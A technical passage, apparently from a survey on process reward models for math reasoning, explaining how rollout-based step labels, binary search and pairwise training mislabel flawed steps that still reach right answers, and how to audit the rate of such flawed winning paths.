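This result is compatible with *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which uses the same binomial model to argue that positive labels with few successes behind them are the least reliable. An unreliable positive label can still be correct. Many of these steps are valid but belong to hard problems, and a higher threshold marks them all as errors. Zhang and colleagues' scores fit this reading, since F1 was the same whether a single success counted as a yes or a no. The 2026 paper's alternative is to measure how far to trust a whole solution by the average soft label of its positive steps. A developer could use this average to leave out doubtful solutions without calling their steps wrong.

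The threshold accounts for only part of the problem. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on 264,000 examples from PRM800K reached an F1 of 56.5, well above the best score in the table.

### Finding the first error by binary search

Running eight rollouts from every step takes a lot of compute. Luo and colleagues' method, OmegaPRM, needs fewer because it looks only for the first error. It starts with a solution that may contain an error, typically one with a wrong answer, and runs eight rollouts from the midpoint. If any of them succeeds, the program treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none does, it searches the first half. It repeats this until one step is left. The number of rollouts grows with K log M instead of KM, where K is the number of rollouts from each step tested and M is the number of steps, so a solution with eight steps takes 24 rollouts instead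 of 64. OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and reuses them. With the same compute, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from rollouts at every step.

Luo and colleagues introduce the search with the words "Assuming no false positives or negatives". This assumption fails if, for example, an eight-step solution with a wrong answer has its first error at step 3, but the completer still repairs the error in one out of five rollouts when it continues from step 4.

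1. The program runs eight rollouts from the end of step 4. With probability 0.83 at least one succeeds, so it treats steps 1 to 4 as correct.
2. It tries the end of step 6. By now the solution has built so much on the error that every rollout fails, which places the supposed error at step 5 or 6.
3. It tries the end of step 5. If these rollouts fail too, it marks step 5 as the first error.

Steps 3 and 4 both get positive labels, even if step 4 depends on the mistake in step 3. Step 5 is labeled as the error, although it may be a correct calculation that uses a wrong number. The search has found the point at which the completer could no longer recover. It never returns to step 3, because a single successful rollout from step 4 settled the labels of all four steps. Running rollouts from every step would often mislabel step 3 too, because the same formula applies there. Using 16 rollouts instead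 of eight would raise the chance of the first labeling mistake to 97%.

The search can also stop too early. If the first four steps are valid but the completer succeeds from them only one time in ten, there is a 0.43 probability that all eight rollouts fail and the program marks one of the valid steps as wrong.

Both failures appear in real data. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran eight rollouts from every step of the ProcessBench solutions and compared the first step from which all eight failed with the first error that people had marked. They used four completers and measured how often each could solve each problem from scratch. Labels that placed the error too early were mostly on problems the completer could rarely solve. For the stronger Qwen completer, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved. On the problems that completers solved most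 reliably, the labels were usually near the true error, and misses tended to fall after it. Since Ding and colleagues checked every step, these errors come from the hard labels themselves, not from binary search.

Luo and colleagues try to reduce both errors by dropping very easy problems, which tend to produce false positives, and very hard ones, which tend to produce false negatives. They run 32 rollouts for each problem and discard it if all succeed or all fail, though they acknowledge that some noise will remain. The pentagon problem would almost certainly pass this filter, because its rollouts produce both right and wrong answers.

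OmegaPRM's choice of solutions to search can also work in B's favour. It gives priority to wrong-answer rollouts from prefixes with a high success rate, on the reasoning that the model should have avoided these mistakes. The priority score is

0.5^(1 − soft label) × 0.9^(length/500),

with length in tokens, plus a bonus for prefixes that the search has rarely visited. In the illustration, suppose that seven of eight rollouts succeed after B and five of eight after A. The first factor is then 0.92 for B and 0.77 for A. Other things being equal, the program first takes up the failed rollout from B and looks for the error somewhere after B, which it has already accepted.

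### Learning from pairs of steps

Guan and colleagues give up on absolute labels for rStar-Math. They argue that Q-values from a search are too imprecise to say how good a step is, and that even human experts struggle to score steps consistently. But they think the values are reliable enough to tell the best candidates from the worst. After each prefix, they take the two steps with the highest Q-values as positives and the two with the lowest as negatives. The positives must lead to a right answer and the negatives to a wrong one. This gives four pairs, and the team train what they call a process preference model on each pair with the loss

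−log σ(score of the positive step − score of the negative step),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the positive step's score rises above the negative one's. Once the program has chosen the pair, the Q-values play no further part, so errors that leave the selection unchanged do no harm.

Pairs have another advantage over a threshold. Both steps follow the same prefix, so a hard problem lowers the success rates of both. A valid step that succeeds one time in ten would fail most thresholds, but it can still win a pair against a sibling that never succeeds. (For the last step, where identical reasoning rarely leads to different answers, the team compare whole solutions instead, using their average Q-values.)

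To test the method, Guan and colleagues trained a second model to predict the Q-values themselves. It had the same architecture and used data from the same final round of search. They then used each model to guide a search on seven benchmarks and measured how often the final answer was right.

| Benchmark | Model trained on Q-values (%) | Model trained on pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 88.2 | 89.4 |
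| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| College Math | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 79.5 | 80.5 |

The preference model did better on all seven, though the margins are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so its gap of 3.3 points is one problem. The comparison is reasonable evidence that training on pairs makes better use of noisy Q-values. But it measures only final answers, so it can't show whether the model ranks valid steps higher.

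Luo and colleagues also tried pairs and had less success, with 64.2% accuracy at classifying steps, well below their soft labels. Their pairs work differently, because each one has a target between 0 and 1 instead of a definite winner. If the two steps have success rates p and q, they imagine one rollout from each and split ties evenly. The first step is then the preferred one with probability

p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½(1 + p − q).

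For B and A of the illustration this is ½(1 + 0.95 − 0.6), or 0.675 in favour of B.

In rStar-Math, a pair can favour B over A when A has had few visits. If the search visits each once, B reaches the right answer and A fails with probability 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%. The reverse happens with probability 0.6 × 0.05, or 3%. B can then enter the training data as the positive step and A as the negative one, even under a strict rule that every rollout from a negative step must fail. With two visits each, the risk is lower, but A still fails both times 16% of the time. Under the strict rule, A can't be a negative once one of its rollouts succeeds. If A and B then have the two highest Q-values, both become positives against steps like C, and the model learns to prefer B to C just as it learns to prefer A.

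## When a flawed step gets credit

A win count records how many rollouts from a step ended in the right answer, but not how they got there. A rollout from an invalid step may reach the right answer because a later line corrects the mistake, or it may do so with the mistake uncorrected. Checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish these cases, although they have different causes and need different remedies.

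### Repaired and unrepaired successes

An error counts as repaired here if the solution later replaces the false claim, so that the final answer no longer depends on it. Every successful rollout from an invalid step s either contains a repair or doesn't, so

V(s) = P(repair and right answer) + P(no repair and right answer).

The repair rate r in the formulas for hard labels was the sum of both terms. In the invented pentagon problem, step C ("Each vertex is an end of three diagonals") has a value of 0.2, all from repair, because the model reaches 5 only by recounting. Step B ("A polygon has as many diagonals as sides") has a value of 0.95, hardly any of it from repair, because nothing prompts the model to recheck its work once it has reached 5.

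The search over-credits an invalid step relative to a valid sibling when

P(repair and right answer) + P(no repair and right answer) > success rate of the valid sibling.

B meets this condition against step A ("Each of the five vertices is an end of two diagonals"), which succeeds 60% of the time, but C doesn't. The sibling's failures matter as much as the invalid step's successes, since B outranks A only because the model sometimes fails to halve the count. The condition only concerns ranking, so C can still get a positive hard label if a single rollout happens to reach the correct answer.

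### Six routes to the right answer

The table gives an invented pentagon case for each route. Only later repair belongs to the first term of the formula.

| Route | Invalid step | How the solution still reaches 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Later repair | Each vertex is an end of three diagonals. (C) | 15 divided by 2 is not whole, so the model recounts. |
| Error that plays no part | The angles of a pentagon add up to 500 degrees. | The count of diagonals never uses the angles. |
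| Rule that happens to hold here | A polygon has as many diagonals as sides. (B) | The pentagon has five sides. |
| Two errors that cancel | Each vertex is an end of one diagonal. | 5 × 1 = 5, and the model forgets to halve. |
| Unproved generalisation | A triangle has no diagonals and a quadrilateral has 2, so a polygon with n sides has n(n − 3)/2. | The formula is true, though two cases don't prove it. |
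| Recalled answer | There are 5 × 4 = 20 diagonals. | The next line gives the answer as 5, with no reason. |

A model can correct an error without saying so. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into the long private drafts that reasoning models write before answering. In one problem, a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The inserted line was 3 + 4 = 6, and the draft gave her earnings as $20. The model then wrote 3 + 4 = 7 in its answer and gave the correct $18, without mentioning the earlier figure. A program that searches for words such as "wait" would miss this correction.

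An error that later steps don't depend on gets its value from the prefix before it. If the model counts diagonals just as it would have without the wrong angle sum, the false sentence gets the same value as a true but useless one. Some of these errors come after the main derivation is finished. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution that correctly derives the coordinates of a point and then makes a slip while checking them.

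Cancelling errors depend on the model's weaknesses. Suppose that it forgets to halve with probability f. Step A then succeeds with probability 1 − f. After "Each vertex is an end of one diagonal", the model answers 5 if it forgets to halve, and otherwise gets 2.5, which can't be right. If it then recounts correctly with probability q, the value of the false step is

f + (1 − f)q.

With f = 0.4, as in the illustration, A's value is 0.6, and the false step's value is higher than A's once q exceeds one third. Neither the cancelling errors nor the recount would be enough alone to raise it above A's.

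Unlike B, the unproved formula is true. A hexagon problem is enough to show that B is wrong, but the formula gives the right answer for every polygon, so no set of test problems can reveal that the solution lacks a proof of it. Mang and colleagues found unproved claims in the work of strong models too. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 computed the first cases of a number pattern, reached a repeated value, and labeled the pattern periodic without proof.

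If a model remembers the correct answer, every step in the tree can earn credit. Suppose the model writes that answer with probability m regardless of the earlier lines. Every step then has a value of at least m. With m = 0.3 and eight independent rollouts, at least 94% of steps get a positive hard label, whether or not they are valid.

Repaired and unrepaired errors need different remedies. If an error is repaired, a later line in the rollout contradicts the flawed step. A developer can search for such lines and stop counting those rollouts in the step's favour. The full solution may be worth keeping as an example of how to correct a mistake. If the error is not repaired, there is no correction to find, so the developer has to check the step itself. The solution is also a poor training example because it presents bad reasoning as sound.

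Research on label noise has mostly considered flawed steps that are corrected later. Xie and colleagues attribute false-positive labels to the policy's self-correction. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* similarly attributes positive labels based on very few successful rollouts to incidental causes such as later self-correction. That explanation fits C well, but almost every rollout from B succeeds, and none of them corrects it.

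### A classification of unrepaired errors

Mang and colleagues instructed an AI judge to exclude mistakes that the solution itself corrects, such as "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2", so their classification covers only uncorrected errors.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. It wrote four solutions to each of 170 competition and textbook problems. Gemini-2.5-Pro read these 680 solutions alongside reference solutions, reported any errors, explained how the answer could still be right, and drafted a list of error types from its reports. Four doctoral students then judged each solution and assigned the flawed ones to a type, or to "Other" with an explanation. The researchers used the "Other" cases to revise the list. They dropped five problems, one because it needed a missing diagram and four because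 the students found the problem or its solution too hard to judge.

| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0; the solution is x = 2. |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares the rule true for all n. |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writes the correct x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no justification. |
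| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case with the largest area. |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the problem asks for the absolute value of x. |

The counts add up to 131, though one solution can contain several types. The types overlap with the six routes but don't match them exactly. B would probably be a numerical coincidence, while the researchers put cancelling errors under outcome irrelevance.

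A flawed step can lead to the correct answer through a surprisingly specific coincidence. One problem asked for m + n, where m/n is a probability. The correct probability was 7/22 and a faulty method gave 9/20, but both sums are 29. In another problem, the model had to undo a process six times but in effect undid it only twice. The answer was still right because the process returns every point to its starting place after two rounds.

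The largest category is also the most debatable. Dividing by x without ruling out zero counts as invalid under a strict definition of validity, but many teachers would accept the step if x is obviously positive. A stricter or more lenient marker could therefore change the total a good deal. The counts also come from one small model that learned only from final answers, so other models may make these errors in different proportions.

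### Do unexplained answers come from memory?

Miracle steps are the hardest type to explain. Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could reach the answers without its written reasoning by making it give only a final answer. They collected its top 64 candidates using beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs as the model writes. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The rate was 83% for problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% for problems whose solutions had other flaws.

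Mang and colleagues think memorisation contributes significantly. The model may have seen the problem and its answer in training, and recall the answer but not the derivation. They reject the simplicity of the problems as the main explanation because the model solves fewer than 20% of competition problems such as those from AIME in a single attempt, even with written reasoning. They also doubt that the model is guessing. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. OlympiadBench answers include formulas and functions, yet the correct ones appeared in the test about as often.

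But guesses needn't be random. One AIME problem is to count the whole numbers up to 2024 that have a certain property, and the answer is 809. The model's candidates included 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024, and 675 and 1350, which are close to a third and two thirds. The correct answer is close to two fifths. Three of these candidates can't be AIME answers because they are above 999. The model seems more likely to have been making informed guesses than recalling the answer.

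The researchers' main example of a miracle step can be read the same way. The problem is to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation. The model tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n, then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, and then f(n) = n with g(n) = 1, which is correct. The model gives no derivation, but these are the simplest functions to try.

A third possibility is that the model computes the answer internally before it writes anything. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked for hidden intermediate results in short addition and subtraction problems. The model's internal state combined the numbers, but the tests could not establish that it contained the result, and the written reasoning did not use such a value. This is weak support for hidden computation, although the problems were much simpler than olympiad problems.

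The gap between 83% and 63% can't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict it. Miracle steps occur, by definition, when the model gets the right answer without deriving it, so they should be more common on problems where the answer is easy to reach some other way. The sample may also be small. If the comparison uses only the 21 miracle steps in the table, the 83% has a margin of error of about 16 points. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link with memorisation is correlational and that simplicity, guessing and approximation may contribute.

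Editing the questions would be a better test. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) proposes this for models that answer grade-school problems correctly with no written reasoning. If a small edit changes the right answer, a model that relies on memory will tend to repeat the old one, while a model that reasons should adapt. The reasoning model should also still succeed if the edit changes only the wording. If the pentagon in the illustration were changed to a hexagon, a model that recalls the old answer would give 5, one that uses B's rule would give 6, and one that counts properly would give 9.

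Whether the model recalls the correct answer or guesses it makes no difference to the step labels, because either way the answer doesn't depend on the written steps, and they all get credit. The remedy differs, though, because fresh problems prevent recall but not good guesses.

### What raises the risk

The simplest risk is that the answer can be guessed. On a question with four choices, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so a step that completely ruins the reasoning still gets a positive hard label from eight rollouts 90% of the time. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) examined 30 cases in which models reached the right answer after an irrelevant passage was planted in their reasoning. In five of them, the model was right by chance, for example on a multiple-choice question. When Liao, Chen and colleagues built a test of self-correction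 for *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), they left out a multiple-choice benchmark because models could guess the answers, and preferred recent problems that models were less likely to have seen in training.

A completer that checks its own work also recovers from more bad steps. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following ones. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, the reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, they had more logical failures (51.1% versus 41.4%) but still did well because they recovered from more of them. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the instruction-following models recovered more often.

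A stronger completer does better from both valid and invalid steps, so it doesn't necessarily score an invalid step above a valid sibling, but it can shrink the difference between them. If a completer always solved the problem, regardless of the earlier steps, every step would get a value of 1 and the win counts would contain no information about validity.

Longer solutions leave more room for both repairs and harmless errors. If each step has a 2% chance of a slip that doesn't affect the answer, 18% of ten-step solutions contain at least one, and 87% of hundred-step solutions do. Assuming equal, independent chances is crude, but Mang and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they trained a model to reason more fully. Its solutions were longer and contained more of these errors.

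### How often models repair an error

These risks would matter less if models rarely recovered from their mistakes, and small open models often fail to recover. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ*, tested four such models on GSM8K and MATH problems that each model solved in some attempts but not others. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each flawed solution. Theron cut the solution off after that step and had the model continue from there eight times. In some runs, he first added the sentence "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", with the step's number in place of k. For comparison, he also had the models continue from valid steps at similar depths.

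| Share of continuations (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer after an error | 21.4 | 13.4 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Right answer after an error and the added sentence | 37.0 | 35.2 | 13.3 | 43.0 |
| Right answer after a valid step | 92.6 | 81.8 | 69.7 | 93.8 |
| Words of doubt or correction after an error | 1.4 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

Even when the added sentence identified the wrong step, no model reached the right answer in as many as half of its continuations. The gap between valid and invalid steps is large. Selection inflates it somewhat, because the valid steps come from solutions that the judge found sound throughout, but is unlikely to explain all of it. On average, then, an invalid step in these models ranks well below a valid sibling. Cases like B, where the error does not make the answer wrong, are exceptions.

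Hard labels can produce false positives even when the recovery rate is low. If rollouts from each of Qwen's errors succeeded at the average rate of 21.4%, eight rollouts per error would give 85% of the errors a positive label. For Phi-4, with an average of 3.0%, the figure would be 22%. The true shares are probably lower, because rollouts succeed often from some errors and never from others.

The last row of the table relates to the two terms of the value formula. Qwen reached the right answer in 21.4% of its continuations, but only 1.4% contained any of the words that Theron searched for, such as "wait", "mistake" or "recalculate". So at least 20 of the 21.4 points came from silent repairs or from errors that stayed in the solution, which the word search can't distinguish. A filter that relies on explicit corrections would miss nearly all of these continuations.

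Reasoning models recover from planted errors much more often. In experiments by Phan and colleagues, three models based on DeepSeek-R1 left the planted error in their drafts and still gave the right final answer on 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems. They openly corrected the error on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it on 42.7% of the same problems and on 81.9% of harder ones from MATH. Models also recovered without openly correcting the error on newly written problems that none of them could have memorised.

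Phan and colleagues interpret this as a hidden ability to detect errors. To test whether the models were simply solving the problem again, they hid the question, and most of the recoveries remained. But the planted line still showed the numbers 3 and 4, so a model could redo the sum from the draft alone. The false line earns credit under either explanation, so the step's value is the same.

However, tests with planted errors probably overestimate how often models recover. The same models seldom did so after making their own mistakes. R1-8B's draft reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and the model still gave the right answer in about one in nine of those cases (1.9% of all problems). In the other combinations of model and benchmark, the share was one in eleven or less. A model is presumably inclined to repeat its own mistake, but not necessarily one that someone else inserted.

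In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) compared planted errors with natural ones. They trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplications and small Sudokus. A fifth of the worked solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 learned to recognise 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural errors, which the same base model had made after ordinary training. On multiplication it recognised 78% of the natural errors and corrected 40%. In a quarter of the cases where it failed, it repeated the original mistake. The planted errors closely resembled the natural ones, so unfamiliarity alone probably doesn't explain these results.

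Tree search often uses the same model to propose steps and to complete the rollouts. The model then continues from its own mistakes, so the lower recovery rates are the better guide. A separate completer continues from another model's mistakes and may repair more of them.

Model size can also affect how much a flawed opening lowers accuracy. Liao and colleagues collected 53 competition problems, each with a bad opening that averaged 1,355 tokens, and kept only openings from which two smaller models had failed to recover. They gave these openings to eight open reasoning models as if the models had written them. Most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points of accuracy compared with starting from the bare problem. The largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. Since its average accuracy was the same with or without a bad opening, a search using that model could hardly have detected the bad openings from the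 answers.

Liao and colleagues counted an opening as bad if a model forced to stop there gave a wrong answer, so some of the openings may have been incomplete rather than invalid. In a separate test, they introduced a definite error by changing the final number in correct solutions by 1 or 10. They then removed the sentences that announced the answer and had the model continue. A 7-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 was right 94.8% of the time after the unchanged text and 28.5% after the altered text. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. Models seem to recover less often from a wrong number near the end of an otherwise complete solution than from a poor start. But even at 28.5%, eight rollouts would usually include at least one correct answer, if the chance is similar across problems.

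## Measuring how often it happens

Someone has to read a sample of the solutions to estimate what share of a dataset's winning paths are flawed. Models recover from flawed steps at such different rates that a developer can't infer this share from the model's name or size.

### An audit of winning paths

A developer could audit a finished search as follows.

1. Group the winning paths by the difficulty of the problem (the policy's success rate will do) and by the lowest value that the search gave to any step on the path.
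2. Draw paths at random from each group, preferably one per problem, since solutions to the same problem tend to share mistakes.
3. Have two people independently mark the first invalid step in each solution, or report that there is none. A third person settles disagreements.
4. For each flawed path, record whether a later step repairs the error and whether the answer depends on it.
5. Tabulate the marks against the labels from the search.

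Grouping steps by value separates different kinds of error. In the pentagon illustration, step C (three diagonals at each vertex) would fall in a low-value group and step B (as many diagonals as sides) in a high-value one.

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a similar plan for 2,400 solutions. The markers don't see the answer at first, because people who know it is right may read the reasoning less critically. The original target was 1,200 solutions, but if only a tenth of them combine a right answer with bad reasoning, that leaves about 120 examples, too few for the planned comparisons.

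Suppose, with invented numbers, that markers read 200 winning paths drawn at random and find an invalid step in 24. The estimated rate is 24/200, or 12%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5 points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many paths.

If hard problems make up a larger share of the sample than of the dataset, the developer has to weight the groups. Suppose the sample has 100 paths from easy problems, 4 of them flawed, and 100 from hard problems, 20 of them flawed. If easy problems supply 80% of all winning paths in the dataset, the overall rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%, well below the unweighted 12%.

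The last stage shows which labels to distrust. Suppose every step in the 200 paths had eight rollouts, counting the winning path as one of them. Marking stops at the first error, so each flawed path contributes one invalid step.

| Successes out of 8 | Valid steps | First errors | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 90 | 10 | 10.0% |
| 3–5 | 340 | 6 | 1.7% |
| 6–8 | 674 | 8 | 1.2% |

The usual hard label would mark all 24 errors as correct, because every step on a winning path has at least one success. Requiring three successes would catch ten of them but would also reject 90 valid steps. The eight errors in the bottom row resemble step B, and no reasonable threshold would catch them.

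This audit can find only false-positive labels. To count false negatives, the developer also has to sample paths that end in wrong answers, where valid early steps may have negative labels.

### Changing the numbers

The developer can run a cheaper test without an expert reader by changing the numbers in the problem, applying the solution's rule to the new version and checking the answer. Step B's rule, for example, fails on a hexagon. *AdaR* (2025) describes the principle behind this test: a problem is a template with numbers filled in, and the correct method shouldn't depend on those numbers.

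The probe has to apply a step's underlying rule to the new problem rather than copy its wording. Step A of the illustration, "Each of the five vertices is an end of two diagonals", is true of the pentagon, but a hexagon has three diagonals at each vertex. If the steps were copied word for word, the valid step A would fail on the hexagon and the invalid step C would pass. The probe therefore works best on steps that state a general rule, as B does, or on solutions that a program can rerun with new inputs.

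The new problem must also have a solution. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* checked this for its edited grade-school problems with a strong model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. The paper also tested the model on reworded versions with the same numbers, and its answers usually matched the original answers, often more than 95% of the time.

One edit to the problem may not be enough to expose a flawed step. In the example from Mang and colleagues, the model undid two rounds of a process instead of six because it counted each of a round's three operations as a whole round. If the problem asked for nine rounds, the model would undo three by the same mistake and still get the right answer, because any two rounds cancel out and both numbers are odd. With five rounds, it would stop partway through a round and get the wrong point.

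Failing the probe is strong evidence against a rule. Passing is weaker evidence in its favor, because a true but unproved formula always passes, and so does a solution with an error that doesn't affect its answer.

### Published rates

Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model from 2024. They then had people check a random selection of the solutions with correct answers for flawed steps. The table compares their results with Zheng and colleagues' figures for the share of correct-answer solutions in ProcessBench that contain an error.

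| Problem set | Flawed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (%) | Flawed, ProcessBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| MATH | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 43.4 | 51.8 |

Both columns rise steeply with difficulty. In ProcessBench, the rise appears for each of the twelve models that wrote the solutions, and no single model stands out. But the ProcessBench figures reflect the benchmark more than the models, because Zheng and colleagues balanced the sample and discarded solutions on which the markers couldn't agree.

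Mang and colleagues found a similar level in Qwen3-4B, a newer small model, after it was trained on final answers alone. Human markers judged 152 of its 403 right-answer solutions to competition-level problems (38%) to be flawed. General-purpose models may do worse than specialised ones. In their study of search budgets, Wang and colleagues found more flawed winning paths among general models than among mathematical ones on AIME problems.

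*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined more recent, stronger models. The researchers collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert-written questions. The answers were right in 154 of the solutions. The final labels combined physicists' marks with the verdicts of a debate between two models. The physicists marked about three quarters of the solutions. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

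How many of the 154 count as flawed depends heavily on the definition:

| What counts as a flaw | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any false step | 24 | 15.6% |
| Any false step, except in a repaired or exploratory passage | 16 | 10.4% |
| A false step in the argument for the answer itself | 2 | 1.3% |

Most of the other errors were in side remarks or in calculations that could be slightly off without changing the result. In one of the two serious cases, the question was whether a certain violin resonance moves up or down in frequency when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The frequency falls too, so the answer was right.

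The 15.6% is not directly comparable with the older mathematics figures. Yeadon and colleagues didn't count a plausible claim as false just because the solution omitted its proof, while Mang and colleagues treated unproved generalisations as flaws. The result is good evidence that strong models can have a low rate of serious errors on hard questions, but two cases are far too few to estimate that rate well.

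*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counted shortcuts instead of false steps. A solution takes a shortcut if it reaches the answer by guessing, searching or extending a pattern when the problem calls for a derivation. A panel of three models judged 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote for contest problems and HLE questions. Among solutions with right answers, the panel flagged shortcuts in 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 44.1% of GPT-4.1's. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the share with shortcuts was 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on HLE.

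A shortcut can still be valid reasoning. In one example, a model finds six consecutive primes with a given product by testing numbers near the product's sixth root. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But once the six primes multiply to the given product, the answer is certain, because a whole number has only one prime factorisation.

They also call their rates lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found but wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. That doesn't follow for low rates, because with those error rates the panel overstates the rate whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions contain a shortcut, as false alarms then outnumber misses. The panel's rate on easy problems was 2.2%, far below 17%, which suggests that it raises fewer false alarms there, so error rates measured on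 one set of problems may not apply to another.

Models reach right answers through flawed reasoning much more often on contest problems that demand a proof. Mahdavi and colleagues read model solutions to 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that they found fully correct reasoning behind only 12.5% of o1's right answers and none of DeepSeek R1's. In the 2026 paper's own tests, the best and largest models had a smaller gap between right answers and right reasoning.

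None of these samples came from a tree search that used the answer key to choose which branches to explore. Such a search revisits branches that have led to correct answers and uses the most compute on the hardest problems, so its successful paths may well have a higher rate of flawed reasoning than ordinary samples from the same model.

### Four leading models on 32 problems

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading 2025 models on 32 problems. Each model wrote one solution per problem, and people checked the solutions that reached the right answer.

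| Model | Flawed / right answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4 / 29 | 13.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8 / 27 | 29.6% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking | 11 / 26 | 42.3% |
| o4-mini | 12 / 25 | 48.0% |

On one geometry problem, every model's solution failed to account for the different orders in which four points could lie on a line. So the strongest models of the time still made errors of this kind.

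The percentages can't serve as general rates because the researchers picked only problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with flawed reasoning. Such problems presumably have an easy wrong route to the right answer. Suppose 5% of all problems have such a route, and a model takes it 40% of the time and makes no other errors. Its general rate would be 2%, but its rate would be 40% on a test made up only of those problems.

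The ranking is uncertain too. With so few solutions, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 31% for GPT-5 and from about 30% to 67% for o4-mini. o4-mini also wrote very brief solutions, and the researchers caution that missing steps may have raised its rate.

### Limits of human marks

People agree much more often on whether a solution contains an error than on where it is. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators marked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but 43% of the time on the exact step. Agreement on the step rose to 64% when labels one step apart counted as a match. The share of flawed paths in an audit is therefore more reliable than a table of step labels. The annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and drops it.

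Benchmark builders often throw out disputed cases. *LSR-Ben* discarded about 15% of its material, partly for other reasons, and ProcessBench discarded about twice that share. Removing disputed solutions makes a test cleaner, but it can bias the measured rate of flawed solutions if the disputed ones are flawed more or less often than the rest. An auditor can instead keep them and report two rates, one counting them all as flawed and one counting them all as sound.

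Whether to count the 22 less serious errors in the physics solutions depends on the purpose of the audit. A developer who wants accurate step labels should count them, since each is a false statement with a positive label. If the developer is worried that a model will learn to reach answers by bad arguments, the two serious cases matter most.

Stopping at the first error can miss more serious ones. If a solution has a harmless slip in step 2 and relies on a false rule in step 5, the markers record only the slip, and nobody checks the labels of the later steps. Yeadon and colleagues marked the first false step because deciding which error did the most damage would require a second, less reliable judgment. In an audit with only 24 flawed paths, though, the markers could read each one to the end.

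The answer key also needs checking, because a path that ends in a wrong answer earns credit if the key has the same error. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 HLE physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

### Why best-of-N accuracy hides the fault

Developers often judge a PRM by best-of-N accuracy, how often its top-scored solution out of N has the right answer. A PRM that picks a flawed solution with the right answer gets full credit. In the pentagon illustration, it gets the same credit for choosing a solution built on B as for choosing one built on A. If every solution with the right answer is flawed, a PRM that rejects them all may choose a wrong answer and get no credit, even though it judged the steps correctly.

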